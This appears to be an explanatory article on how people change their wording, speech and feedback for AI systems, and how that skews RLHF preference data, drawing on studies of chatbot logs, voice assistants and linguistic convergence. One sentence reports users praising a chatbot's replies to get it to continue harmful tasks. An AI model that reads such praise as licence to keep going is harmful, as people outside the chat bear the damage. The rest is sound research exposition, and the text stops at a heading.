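# How people adapt their language and behaviour to AI systems, and what this does to preference learning

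## What does it mean to adapt to a machine, and why does it matter for preference learning?

People adjust their language and behaviour to suit whoever they are dealing with, including machines. They type keywords into a search engine, give a voice assistant short commands, and skip a song they enjoy so that a music app won't play more like it. In preference learning, developers train AI systems on records of what people typed, chose and approved of, and they usually treat those records as evidence of what people want. If people behave differently because they are dealing with a machine, the records partly reflect the machine they were adapting to.

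Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, has mostly studied how to adapt AI to people. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and concluded that the field often treats alignment as a static, one-way process in which developers adapt the system and people stay the same. Their framework adds a second process, in which people change how they think and act to fit the AI.

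### Want, request and feedback

Suppose someone with an ailing parent in another city wants help deciding whether to move nearer. They type "pros cons moving cities" into a chatbot.

The *want* is what the person would like to get from the exchange, whether or not they say it, which here is help with a decision about a sick parent. The *request* is what they type to get it, here just four words. *Feedback* is any later sign of approval or disapproval, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, a second try at the request, or closing the window.

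Users give a good deal of feedback inside the conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, adopt a scheme with one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, says the answer was wrong, says it was wrong and corrects it, or asks for missing information. Someone who reads a generic list about moving and replies "ok but my dad is sick" has given feedback and has also mentioned the reason for the request for the first time.

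Shen and colleagues draw finer distinctions between possible targets for an AI system, including what I instruct it to do, what I intend, what my behaviour reveals I prefer, and what I would want if I were rational and informed. "Want" as used here is closest to intention. The person knows that the parent is the issue, so we can see that the request leaves something out without a theory of hidden or idealised desires.

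Whether those four words are an *adaptation* depends on what the person would have done with a different listener. Somebody who sends clipped messages to everyone has not adapted to anything. Somebody who would have told a friend about the parent, but thinks a chatbot can only manage general lists, has. (A person might also keep the parent out of it for privacy. That is a response to the system too, though not to what it can understand.)

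### How a model learns from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers train a language model to answer questions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's canonical case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the details.

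Most of the requests used to train InstructGPT came from customers typing into the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models, and a team of about 40 contractors wrote the rest. The contractors also wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. For each of 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. OpenAI used those rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a request and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. In the last step, the assistant answered requests from a set of 31,000, all from customers. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to score higher, with a penalty for answering too differently from how it did before this step.

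A user might type "pros cons moving cities" and get one of two answers. One sorts rents, jobs and climate into pros and cons, and the other asks what is prompting the move. Even a careful contractor may well pick the list, because they see only those four words and never meet the user. Training then makes the assistant more likely to answer similar requests with lists. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the writer intended and to skip requests where the task was very unclear, and they acknowledge that a labeler's reading could differ from what the user meant. Their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they agreed with the users.

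Reward models of this kind usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one item beats another in a comparison:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

In this formula, x is the request, and y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it. The term r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to answer y as a reply to request x. P is the probability that a person comparing the two answers picks y₁. The symbol σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, the result is about 0.73, and if it scores three points higher, about 0.95.

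*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows how the Bradley–Terry formula follows from assumptions about how people choose. Suppose each answer has a fixed worth to a person, who perceives that worth with a random error and chooses whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and all follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. The model therefore allows for people who are inconsistent, but not for people who lean the same way every time because of what they believe about the machine, since that is not random error.

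Developers fit the reward model r by adjusting it until the answers people chose score above the ones they rejected. For each comparison, they minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). This quantity is about 0.05 when the chosen answer scores three points higher than the rejected one and about 3.05 when it scores three points lower, so the comparisons that the current scores get wrong change r the most.

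The formula's predictions depend only on differences in score, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of them. Because each comparison holds the request fixed, even adding a different constant for each request would change nothing. Comparisons can therefore rank the answers to "pros cons moving cities", but they cannot show that the person would have done better to ask something else. The formula also has no symbol for what the person wants and uses the request x in its place.

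After a model's initial training, developers now do more than train it on comparisons. Lambert also lists instruction tuning, where the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power. But no program can check advice on whether to move closer to a parent, so for questions like that developers still depend on somebody's judgement of which answer is better.

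### The assumption at issue

The usual technical term for this assumption is that behaviour is *exogenous*, meaning that it depends on the user and not on the platform's algorithm. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes platforms as treating behaviour this way, and gives the example of a skipped YouTube video. If people skip only what bores them, YouTube can use the skip to predict what they will enjoy anywhere. But if someone skips an interesting video because they fear a flood of similar ones, the skip also depends on how they think the algorithm works. In the paper's game-theoretic model, this can help the platform while the algorithm stays fixed, because users supply cues it would otherwise miss. It becomes a problem when the platform uses data gathered under one algorithm to predict behaviour under another.

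Their model describes a platform that keeps updating its profile of a single user, so its results do not apply directly to chatbots. The worry is still relevant, though, because a developer who trains next year's assistant on this year's requests is using data gathered under one system to build a different one.

From early on, what people asked of a language model depended on the model. The original GPT-3 was built to continue text, and Ouyang and colleagues report that customers seldom sent it plain instructions, so labelers had to write the first batch. The prompts customers did send were "designed specifically for GPT-3". Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that training on these prompts implicitly aligned the model to what customers thought it valuable to "currently use the API for". Such a dataset leaves out anything customers want but think no machine can do.

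But the same paper also reports a reassuring result. Labelers' preferences between the models hardly changed when the evaluation used prompts written for GPT-3 instead of prompts written for InstructGPT, even though people had written their requests to the two models in very different forms.

Feedback can also depend on how it is collected. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of a simulated drive in which a vehicle collects coins on its way to a goal. The researchers varied the information people saw, the training they received beforehand and the wording of the question. Each change shifted people's choices in at least some conditions, even though the value of each coin, move and goal stayed fixed. The study used multi-step driving tasks, not chatbot answers. For chatbots, Lambert says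 the effect of small interface changes on users is not well studied, but observes that a user can think a reasoning model less intelligent because it replied too fast.

### Rewording, substitution and changed feedback

*Rewording* changes how a person expresses a want but leaves the want recoverable from the request. Ouyang and colleagues describe two ways to get a story about a frog. A person can ask for one or, with a model that continues text, type the opening of the story and let the model finish it. Nobody would ask another person for a story the second way, but any reader can still tell what the writer wants.

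*Substitution* goes further. Instead of asking for what they want, the person asks for something they think the machine can handle. The person with the ailing parent has done this if they settled on a general list because they thought the real question was beyond a chatbot. But substitution can't be identified from the words alone. Another person, with healthy parents and a job offer, might type the same four words and want exactly a general list. That person is rewording, by shortening a full question to keywords.

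People can also give *changed feedback*, reacting differently because they are dealing with a machine, even if what they want and what they ask for stay the same. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spotify listener who ignores a song they like, in case the service recommends too many others like it, and a TikTok user who "hearts" a video they did not enjoy to see more from its creator. Both are *strategizing*, that is, changing their behaviour towards an algorithm to change what it does later. Liu and colleagues found chatbot users doing something similar, praising a model's replies to encourage it to continue with harmful tasks. Changed feedback is not always strategic. Someone who would be disappointed by a bland list from a friend may give a chatbot a thumbs-up for the same list, because it was good for a chatbot.

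Rewording changes x in the formula, but x still expresses what the person wants. After substitution, x expresses a different want, so even a perfect judge of answers to x will reward the wrong ones. Changed feedback leaves x as it was but changes which answer is recorded as the winner.

Evidence for one kind of adaptation is therefore not evidence for another. A researcher who finds that people drop "please" when they write to a chatbot has shown that they reword their requests, but not that they ask for less than they want. To show substitution, the researcher also needs an independent record of what people wanted, such as an interview or what the same people asked a human. An experiment on the "like" button is not evidence for either rewording or substitution.

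### Two public chat logs

Companies seldom publish what their users type, so much of the research on requests to chatbots draws on two public collections.

To build the *WildChat* dataset, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Users needed no account and reached the models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, though the users were hardly a cross-section of the public. The release includes a scrambled version of each address, which lets researchers link conversations that may come from one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a larger release that runs to July 2025, and treats its findings about individual users with caution because linked conversations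 may not come from the same person.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023. Visitors to the website could talk to one model or, in Chatbot Arena, put the same question to two and compare the answers. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models, and Liu and colleagues consider WildChat closer to everyday needs. That may overstate the contrast a little, since LMSYS-Chat-1M also includes ordinary one-model chats. Still, a person testing a model may ask a question whose answer they do not need, because they want to see how the model handles it.

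Neither log records what users wanted. The LMSYS release also omits users' votes between answers, so anyone studying feedback in it must infer it from what people typed next. Zhao and colleagues give "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" as an example of an unclear request in WildChat. The user may have wanted a fair price, a list of likely repairs, or reasons not to buy the car.

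## How do people change their speech for voice assistants?

Speech researchers have someone say the same sentence once to a machine and once to a human, then measure the difference. Because the words stay the same, any consistent difference comes from the listener. Chat logs don't allow this comparison because they don't show how users would have said the same thing to a person.

Linguists call speech to a machine *device-directed speech*. They ask whether it is a *register*, a way of speaking that people keep for one kind of listener, like the sing-song many adults use with babies. The review *Linguistic analysis of human-computer interaction* (2024) reports that people commonly speak louder and more slowly to devices than to other people, and that in some studies they also pronounce their vowels more distinctly. People make similar changes for listeners who are hard of hearing or new to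 the language, which suggests they expect the device to have trouble understanding.

### Pace, pitch, loudness and wording

In *Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments*, Cohn and Zellou (2021) recorded 53 young native English speakers. Each participant read out a sentence such as "The word is bat", heard a reply and said the sentence again. The replies came from Amazon's assistant Alexa for half the session and from a recording of a woman for the other half. Both sets of replies followed the same script, in which the speaker was misheard half the time. People spoke more slowly to Alexa than to the recorded woman, with a higher and more varied pitch.

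The differences were tiny, only a few hundredths of a syllable per second in pace and a few hundredths of a semitone in pitch (a semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys). Having any listener made a much larger difference. Participants raised their pitch by about 0.8 of a semitone when answering either voice, compared with reading the sentences to nobody.

In that experiment, both listeners were recordings with a picture on a screen. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) instead used a live person and a real Alexa speaker, both over a video call. The participants were 68 adults and 49 children aged 7 to 12, and each listener misheard four words out of 24. The effect was larger, and the paper's estimates imply that sentences to Alexa lasted roughly 10% longer than sentences to the person. Pitch was also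 higher, by about a quarter of a semitone in children and much less in adults.

The evidence on loudness is less consistent. Several studies report that people speak louder to devices, but Cohn and Zellou found no difference when a headset kept the microphone at a fixed distance from the mouth. They suspect that people in some earlier studies spoke up because the device was further away. Distance can't easily explain the louder speech in one set of recordings they had in mind, of German speakers talking with Alexa. Raveh, Siegert and colleagues (2019) report in *Three's a Crowd?* that these participants wore headsets and sat about equally far from Alexa and from the other person. However, the participants said different things to Alexa than to the person, so the difference in loudness may not be due only to who was listening.

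Studies of pitch variation have found opposite results. Cohn and Zellou's participants varied their pitch more for Alexa. But in the Acoustical Society of America's *Hey Siri, Can You Hear Me?*, which summarises work by the same two researchers, people varied it less for voice assistants. In the Across Acoustics podcast episode *Why don't speech recognition systems understand African American English?*, Michelle Cohn suggests that the flatter speech may mimic the monotone people associate with machines.

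The evidence on vowels is also mixed. When people speak very clearly, they make vowels such as "ee", "ah" and "oo" more distinct from one another. Burnham, Joeffry and Rice (2010) found longer and more exaggerated vowels in speech to a computer avatar than in speech to a human, even before the computer had made a mistake. Cohn and Zellou found no such general difference for Alexa.

Scripted experiments can't show how people choose their words, so the evidence on phrasing comes from less controlled studies. *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), a review of research on talking to computers, reports that people change topic less often with a computer than with a human and ask for confirmation more often. According to *Modality Dropout for Multimodal Device Directed Speech Detection* (2023), people also tend to leave out "uh" and "um" when giving an assistant a command. In the podcast, Cohn gives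 the example of a speaker who might tell an assistant, "get weather in LA on Thursday", but ask their father, "what's the weather gonna be like in LA on Tuesday?" The request to the assistant is reworded so that it is less chatty and no longer a question, but its meaning is still clear.

Engineers use these habits. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a system that decides whether somebody is talking to a device or to another person, with one stage built around loudness, pace and pitch. This doesn't prove that people have a special voice for machines, because in ordinary use their words and their distance from the microphone often change too.

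Most changes in sound also disappear when software turns the speech into text. If the software works, a slow, careful "set a timer" and a relaxed one become the same three words. A developer who trains a model on transcripts would see changes in wording and any transcription mistakes, but not the raised pitch. A system trained directly on audio would be more exposed to the changes in sound.

### One speaker, several ways of talking to Alexa

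People vary the way they speak to a machine. Raveh and colleagues analysed recordings of 27 German speakers who made appointments and answered trivia questions with Alexa, sometimes alone and sometimes with a second person who talked only to the participant.

The researchers compared each participant's speech when alone with Alexa and when in company, one task at a time. Pitch and loudness each differed significantly in 67% of the comparisons, and pace in 30%. Differences in pitch and loudness were more common among participants who started alone with Alexa (72% and 76% of comparisons) than among those who started in company (60% and 56%).

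These percentages are probably too high, because the test treated two-second slices of one person's speech as separate observations. Neighbouring slices tend to resemble each other, which makes chance differences look significant. The comparison also does not show whether people spoke more or less clearly when others were present, and the paper's results and discussion contradict each other on differences between men and women. The comparison is still a reason not to treat a recording of someone alone with Alexa as typical of how they talk to it in company.

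### What people do after an error

Cohn and Zellou's participants changed their speech in the same ways whether Alexa or the woman misheard them. They repeated the sentence louder, more slowly and at a higher pitch, and they adjusted the misheard vowel. The wrong guess always differed from the right word in how far back in the mouth the speaker forms the vowel, as "bought" differs from "bat", and people moved their back vowels further back.

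That similarity may depend on how often the listener fails. In an experiment by Cohn, Ferenc Segedin and Zellou (2022), summarised in *Linguistic analysis of human-computer interaction*, people exaggerated their vowels more after mistakes by Apple's assistant Siri than after a human's when mistakes were fairly rare. The difference disappeared when both listeners got most words wrong. Cohn and Zellou suggest that speakers who are already being as clear as possible, and still fail half the time, may see no point in trying harder for one listener than for the other. In the study by Cohn and colleagues, where listeners misheard only one word in six, speakers also raised their pitch more to correct Alexa than to correct the person, and children did this most.

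Over-clear speech, or *hyperarticulation*, can itself cause errors. In *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution*, Oviatt, Levow and colleagues (1998) used a simulated speech system with deliberate errors built in, and compared how people said the same words just before and after each error. In their earlier experiments, people correcting an error had taken 12% longer to say the same thing, with 92% more pauses, and the pauses were 75% longer.

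People changed their speech more when the system made more errors. When it got 6.5% of utterances wrong, speakers mainly stretched their speech. At 20%, they also pronounced consonants more crisply, stumbled less and ended on a falling pitch. In the 1998 experiment, people stretched their speech and paused after every type of error tested. When the system got only part of a sentence wrong, they emphasised that part by changing its length, pitch and loudness.

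Speech recognisers of the time were trained mostly on recordings of people who had not just been misheard. When a user over-pronounced after an error, their speech was less like those recordings, so the system was more likely to fail again. Oviatt and colleagues call this a "cycle of recognition failure". It resembles the problem Cen and colleagues describe for recommender systems, but is easier to fix. A listener can usually tell which words the irritated user is saying, so developers can correctly label recordings of over-pronounced speech and train on them.

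People can also change their words or switch to another way of entering information, instead of repeating the same words more carefully. In *Error resolution during multimodal human-computer interaction* (Oviatt and VanGent, 1996), people who could choose between input methods did both to deal with errors.

In *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022) gave Alexa to nine families with children, none of whom had used it before, and followed their use at home for five weeks. Both adults and children became less likely to repeat themselves after a misunderstanding, while their use of other ways to fix it didn't measurably change. They found no effect of age on which method people chose. By contrast, in a Swedish museum study cited by Cohn and colleagues, children tended to get louder and more exaggerated while adults rephrased. Nine families may be too few to reveal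 such a difference.

### Why adapting costs some speakers more

Speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found error rates up to twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. Georgia Tech (2024) describes a later comparison that also covered Chicano English and Spanglish. In that comparison, men who spoke minority dialects got the least accurate transcriptions of any group.

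For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight said they changed their dialect so the technology would understand them. One man described talking "real clear" and avoiding slang. The researchers had picked people who already blamed errors on the way they spoke, so that proportion is weak evidence about African Americans in general. The diaries are better evidence of what adapting is like for those who do it. Two thirds said having to change their speech bothered them, about half said it frustrated them, and some felt self-conscious.

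People whose usual dialect the recogniser handles well may only have to speak a little more slowly. Someone who speaks African American English may also have to give up familiar words and pronunciations, and may still get a worse result. Koenecke and colleagues traced the gap in accuracy mainly to pronunciation and rhythm, not to grammar or vocabulary, so avoiding slang may help less than people hope. Users also can't replace some words, such as the name of a friend they want to call. One participant thought the software recognised only "common non-ethnic names".

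In *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, Cohn, Mengesha, Lahav and Heldreth (2024) asked people to imagine talking to a voice assistant, to a friend or relative, and to a stranger. All 19 participants had had trouble with voice technology, according to AIP Publishing's *From the Journal*. They made 51 requests to each imagined listener, and they spoke more slowly and with less pitch variation to the assistant than to either human.

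The experiment had no comparison group of people who speak other dialects, so it can't show who adapts more. It also measured pace and pitch, not whether people dropped features of their dialect. Because the listeners were imaginary, the speakers may have acted out how they think people talk to machines. Still, they adapted with no device present and no error to correct, so expectation alone can cause the change.

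Better training data would reduce the need for people to adapt their speech. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) reports on a project by Howard University and Google to collect recordings of Black speakers for training speech recognition systems. But if volunteers speak as they would to a voice assistant, the recordings may underrepresent the speech that the systems get wrong.

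### Habits from human talk, or routines for machines?

Researchers have two main explanations for how people treat talking machines. The first is that people carry over habits from human conversation. Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer tutor more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating, much as they might be polite to a person's face. If this explanation holds for Alexa, people should speak to it much as they would to a person in the same situation. The second explanation is that people develop separate routines for machines, based on experience and on what they expect machines to understand. In that case, they should speak differently to Alexa than to a person, even when both behave identically.

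Cohn and Zellou's results partly support both explanations. The first fits the identical repairs and the fact that participants raised their pitch after an excited "Awesome!" or a disappointed "Darn!" from either listener. The second fits the slower, higher-pitched speech that participants used with Alexa throughout the session, because Alexa made no more mistakes than the woman did. Participants were not simply copying Alexa, whose recorded voice was lower and flatter than the woman's.

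Cohn and colleagues favour the explanation that people follow routines for talking to voice assistants. Their participants' sentences still lasted longer with Alexa even when it had just recognised their words correctly. About half of the adults and half of the children thought Alexa was at least a little like a real person, but they made the same overall changes to their speech as everyone else. The children's higher pitch is also consistent with this explanation, since speech recognisers make more errors with children. In one study the paper cites, a voice assistant answered only half of children's questions correctly.

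If routines grow out of bad experiences, people who have had more bad experiences should adapt more. Cohn and Mengesha looked for this pattern among their African American participants and didn't find it. The test was weak because most participants said that technology misunderstood them most or all of the time, which left few others for comparison. Cohn and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Germany, where children aged five and six raised their pitch and volume more for an apparent human than for a voice assistant.

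The two explanations are also harder to tell apart than they look. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), a theoretical paper, brings together studies of how people address different listeners. Adults exaggerate their vowels for babies and foreigners but not for pets, and they raise their pitch for babies and pets but not for foreigners. They seem to choose changes to suit what they think each listener needs. People who speak slowly and clearly to Alexa could then be speaking as they ordinarily do to listeners who struggle to understand, rather than using a routine learned for machines. Comparing speech to Alexa with speech to a fluent adult can't show which it is. Researchers would need to record the same people talking to Alexa, to a child and to someone learning the language, and Cohn and colleagues call for comparisons of this kind.

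People who adjust their speech to what they think an assistant can understand should adjust it less once they find that it understands them, but a learned routine might persist for years after assistants improve. The older evidence is mixed. *The State of Speech in HCI* describes a 1993 study in which differences between speech to a computer and speech to a human shrank as people got used to the task. With Siri, however, people got louder as the session went on.

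Researchers have barely begun to test this with assistants built on large language models. Mahmood, Wang and Huang, in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, placed Alexa speakers in the homes of 15 people aged 66 to 94 for four weeks and recorded 2,552 exchanges. For the last two weeks, they added a version of Alexa that ran on ChatGPT. The study examined errors and how people recovered from them, and did not compare how participants spoke to Alexa with how they spoke to a person. Everyone used the ordinary Alexa first, so any change in how they spoke to the ChatGPT version could also have come from two weeks of practice.

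### Do people stop asking for some things?

The scripted experiments can't answer this, because the researchers chose what people said. The diaries that Mengesha and colleagues collected come closer. After a failure, some participants did the job by hand, opening the timer app themselves or deciding that they might as well have typed the message. They still wanted the timer or the message, but the voice assistant's records would show only a failed request, which could equally mean that they had lost interest.

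*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) reports, from interviews and a survey, that users often stop giving an assistant the type of task it has just got wrong, but try again after a short time. This goes beyond rewording, but it isn't quite substitution, since users aren't asking for a lesser thing in place of what they want. The evidence depends on people's memory of their own behaviour.

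Recordings from people's homes can't fully show how people change their speech for voice assistants, because they don't capture the questions people decide not to ask. If someone has decided that Alexa is no use for questions about their medication and doesn't ask any, their recordings look the same as those of a person who takes no medication.

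## Do people copy a machine's words more than a person's?

Someone who would normally call an object in a picture a "bench" may call it a "seat" after their conversation partner does. This is *convergence*, in which people become more like their partner in words, grammar or sound. It differs from the slow, clear speech people use with voice assistants because it responds to what this particular partner just said. If chatbot users converge, some of the phrasing in their requests comes from the chatbot's recent replies.

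### Why people converge

Howard Giles began developing *communication accommodation theory* in 1973. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) describes how researchers have since extended it to conversations with machines. *Accommodation* is any adjustment of speech to a partner. People can converge on their partner's way of speaking or *diverge* from it, as when someone plays up a regional accent with a rude outsider. They can also misjudge how much to adjust. A nurse who uses baby talk with a sharp eighty-year-old *over-accommodates*, and a doctor who talks to patients in jargon *under-accommodates*. In this theory, people adjust mainly to be understood and liked, though they may also want to assert their own identity.

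Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed in 2004 that the copying comes from a more automatic process, *priming*. Reading or hearing "seat" activates that word in the mind. The word stays active for a while, so it comes more easily the next time the person needs to name the object. Priming doesn't depend on what people believe about their partner.

Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan emphasise *audience design*, or choosing words for a particular listener. A partner who says "seat" has shown that they know the word, so it is safe to use with them. In a 1997 study by Bortfeld and Brennan, native English speakers adopted odd phrases, such as "the chair that can go back and forth" for a rocking chair, from non-native partners who were having trouble.

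*Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) sets out what each explanation predicts for a machine. If only priming causes copying, people should copy a computer as much as they copy a person who uses the same words. If people copy to be liked, they should copy a computer as much as a person or less, since they have no reason to care more about a computer's goodwill. If they copy to be understood (audience design), they should copy computers more than people, as long as they think computers understand less, and they should copy most the computers that seem least capable. These explanations can all be partly right, and their importance may differ between words and grammar.

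### "Bench" or "seat"

Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011), in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, tested these predictions in five experiments. Each participant and a partner took turns naming pictures and picking out the picture the other had named. The researchers told participants the partner was either a person or a computer, but a script supplied the partner's words in every case. Participants tended to reuse their partner's names for things, whether typing or speaking. They copied "computers" more than "humans", and copied "computers" more when the researchers presented them as less capable.

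In a 2010 review, Branigan and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind. Participants first named an object twice, using its usual name, such as "bench", and each time saw their partner pick the right picture. The partner then called the object a "seat", and the participants had to name it again. They switched to "seat" 67% of the time when the partner was presented as a computer and 15% of the time when it was presented as a human.

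Priming can't explain that gap, because both groups had read the same words. Nor can the wish to be liked, because the participants had more reason to please a person than a program. Audience design fits better, although these participants had already watched the computer understand "bench" twice.

The researchers changed people's opinion of the computer by varying only the start-up screen. The "basic" version showed a 1987 copyright date and a magazine review that praised the program's low price but noted its limited features. The other showed a current date and a review admiring its sophisticated technology. The program behaved identically in both cases and made no errors, but people copied the "basic" version more.

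People also seem slow to revise a low opinion of a machine. In a related experiment, participants believed that their human partner was either a native or a non-native speaker of English. With no sign of whether the partner understood them, they copied supposed non-native speakers more than supposed native speakers. The difference disappeared when they could see that the partner had understood the participant's own word. The same evidence did not stop people from copying computers heavily. This comparison is across separate experiments, so it is suggestive at best, but people may keep adapting to a machine's supposed limits after the machine has shown that it doesn't have them.

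### Copying without a human to compare

Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023), in *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*, had students order office supplies through a simulated chatbot. The chatbot always used the less common of two names for an item, such as "sofa" instead of "couch". Thirty students who never saw the chatbot's names used the less common one 21.7% of the time. Three other groups of thirty saw the chatbot's names first, and they differed in what happened when a student typed "couch":

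| What the chatbot did with the usual name | How often students used the chatbot's name |
|---|---|
| Always understood it | 66.5% |
| Understood it half the time | 72.2% |
| Never understood it | 76.4% |

Seeing the chatbot's word made the students about 45 percentage points more likely to use it, even when the chatbot understood both words. Learning that the chatbot understood only its own word added about 10 points. The students copied just as much in the first third of the experiment as in the last.

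Ostrand and colleagues suggest that people start out assuming they must match a chatbot's words. That may be right, but the study had no human partner, so it can't show whether students would have copied a person less. They also argue that priming can't be the whole explanation, because about seven other items came between reading a name and typing it, and because the groups differed. The difference between groups is good evidence that understanding mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the initial 45 points came from priming.

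In *Communication style adaptation in human-computer interaction*, Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether people keep copying a voice assistant's style after the conversation ends. They had 133 people talk to an assistant that was either polite or not, and either machine-like or natural in its phrasing. People adapted to both aspects of its style during the conversation, but the researchers found no adaptation in a later communication task. The assistant's style also made no difference to how people rated it, which the researchers take as a sign that people adapted without noticing. The results are consistent with people adjusting to their current partner, but also with priming that fades quickly.

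### Grammar and the sound of the voice

If people copy machines because they think machines are limited, a crude robotic voice should make them copy more. In *Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices*, Cowan, Branigan and colleagues (2015) tested whether this holds for grammar. First, 63 people rated a computer with a robotic voice as less advanced, flexible and competent than one with a human-like voice.

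In the first of two experiments, 42 people played a spoken picture game with a person, a robotic-sounding computer or a human-sounding one. Each partner sometimes said things like "the chef handing the jug to the waitress" and sometimes "the chef handing the waitress the jug". Participants used the "to" form more often straight after hearing it than after hearing the alternative, by 12 percentage points with the person, 15 with the robotic-sounding computer and 20 with the human-sounding one.

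These differences between partners were not statistically significant. With only 14 people per partner, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the pattern doesn't support audience design, since people copied the more competent-sounding computer slightly more than the robotic one.

The second experiment, with 57 people, tested the choice between a common phrasing, "the red circle", and an unusual one, "the circle that's red". People used the unusual form in only about 2% of their descriptions. They used it a little more after hearing it, and again the type of partner made no significant difference. Because the partner understood everything in both experiments, participants never had a practical reason to think about its limits.

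These results may differ from those for "bench" and "seat" because they concern grammar rather than words. People easily notice that they can choose between two names, but few notice a choice between "handing the waitress the jug" and "handing the jug to the waitress". An earlier typed experiment supports this explanation. People copied a computer's sentence structure more than a person's when they had to describe the same action and so reuse the verb, which may have made the choice of structure more obvious. When the verb changed, they copied both equally. Speech is a less likely explanation for the difference, since Branigan and colleagues found their effect in speech too.

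In *Does voice anthropomorphism affect lexical alignment in speech-based human-computer dialogue?*, Cowan and Branigan (2015) found that speakers strongly copied the names used by both human and computer partners, and that a more human-like computer voice made no difference. People may respond more to a magazine review that calls a program limited, because it is a clearer warning than a robotic voice.

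### Measuring convergence in real ChatGPT conversations

These machines were all simulations or simple assistants, and the main experiments had people choose between two names or two sentence forms. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) instead studied ordinary ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat log, in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish.

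Blevins used a measure that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee introduced in 2011:

Conv(B→A, t) = P(b shows t given a shows t) − P(b shows t)

Here A and B are the two partners, a is a message from A, b is B's reply, and t is a feature of language, such as a negation ("not", "never"). The measure compares how often B uses the feature just after A uses it with how often B uses it in general.

Suppose ChatGPT sends ten messages and a user replies to each. Four of ChatGPT's messages contain a negation, and so do three of the user's replies to those four. One of the other six replies also contains a negation. The user therefore uses a negation in 3/4 of replies that follow one and in 4/10 of all replies, so the score is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. A score of zero would mean ChatGPT's negations made no difference to the user's, and a negative score would mean the user used negations less often after ChatGPT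 used one than they did overall.

Blevins applied the measure to nine types of *function word*, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "she" that people choose with little thought, and to the 100 most frequent nouns in each set of conversations. For a human comparison, Blevins used two English collections, DailyDialog, which contains everyday conversations, and the Ubuntu corpus, in which people help one another with computer problems in a chat room. The English scores were:

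| Who is converging | Function words | Nouns | Negations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, towards its users | .068 | .442 | .213 |
| Users, towards ChatGPT | .035 | .141 | .081 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 | −.005 |
| People asking for Ubuntu help | .022 | .104 | .012 |
| People giving Ubuntu help | .020 | .103 | .011 |

Users converged towards ChatGPT about as much as people converged towards each other. ChatGPT converged towards its users about twice as much on function words and three times as much on nouns, and it converged more than they did in all eight languages. An earlier paper, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), similarly found that language models often match a conversation's style far more closely than people do.

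Negations are an exception. Users matched ChatGPT's negations noticeably, while people in the human conversations showed no significant convergence on them. Blevins suggests that ChatGPT's own heavy matching may have caused this. If ChatGPT repeats a user's "not" and the user then says "not" again, the user gets a positive convergence score without having changed their language.

### How far to trust the match

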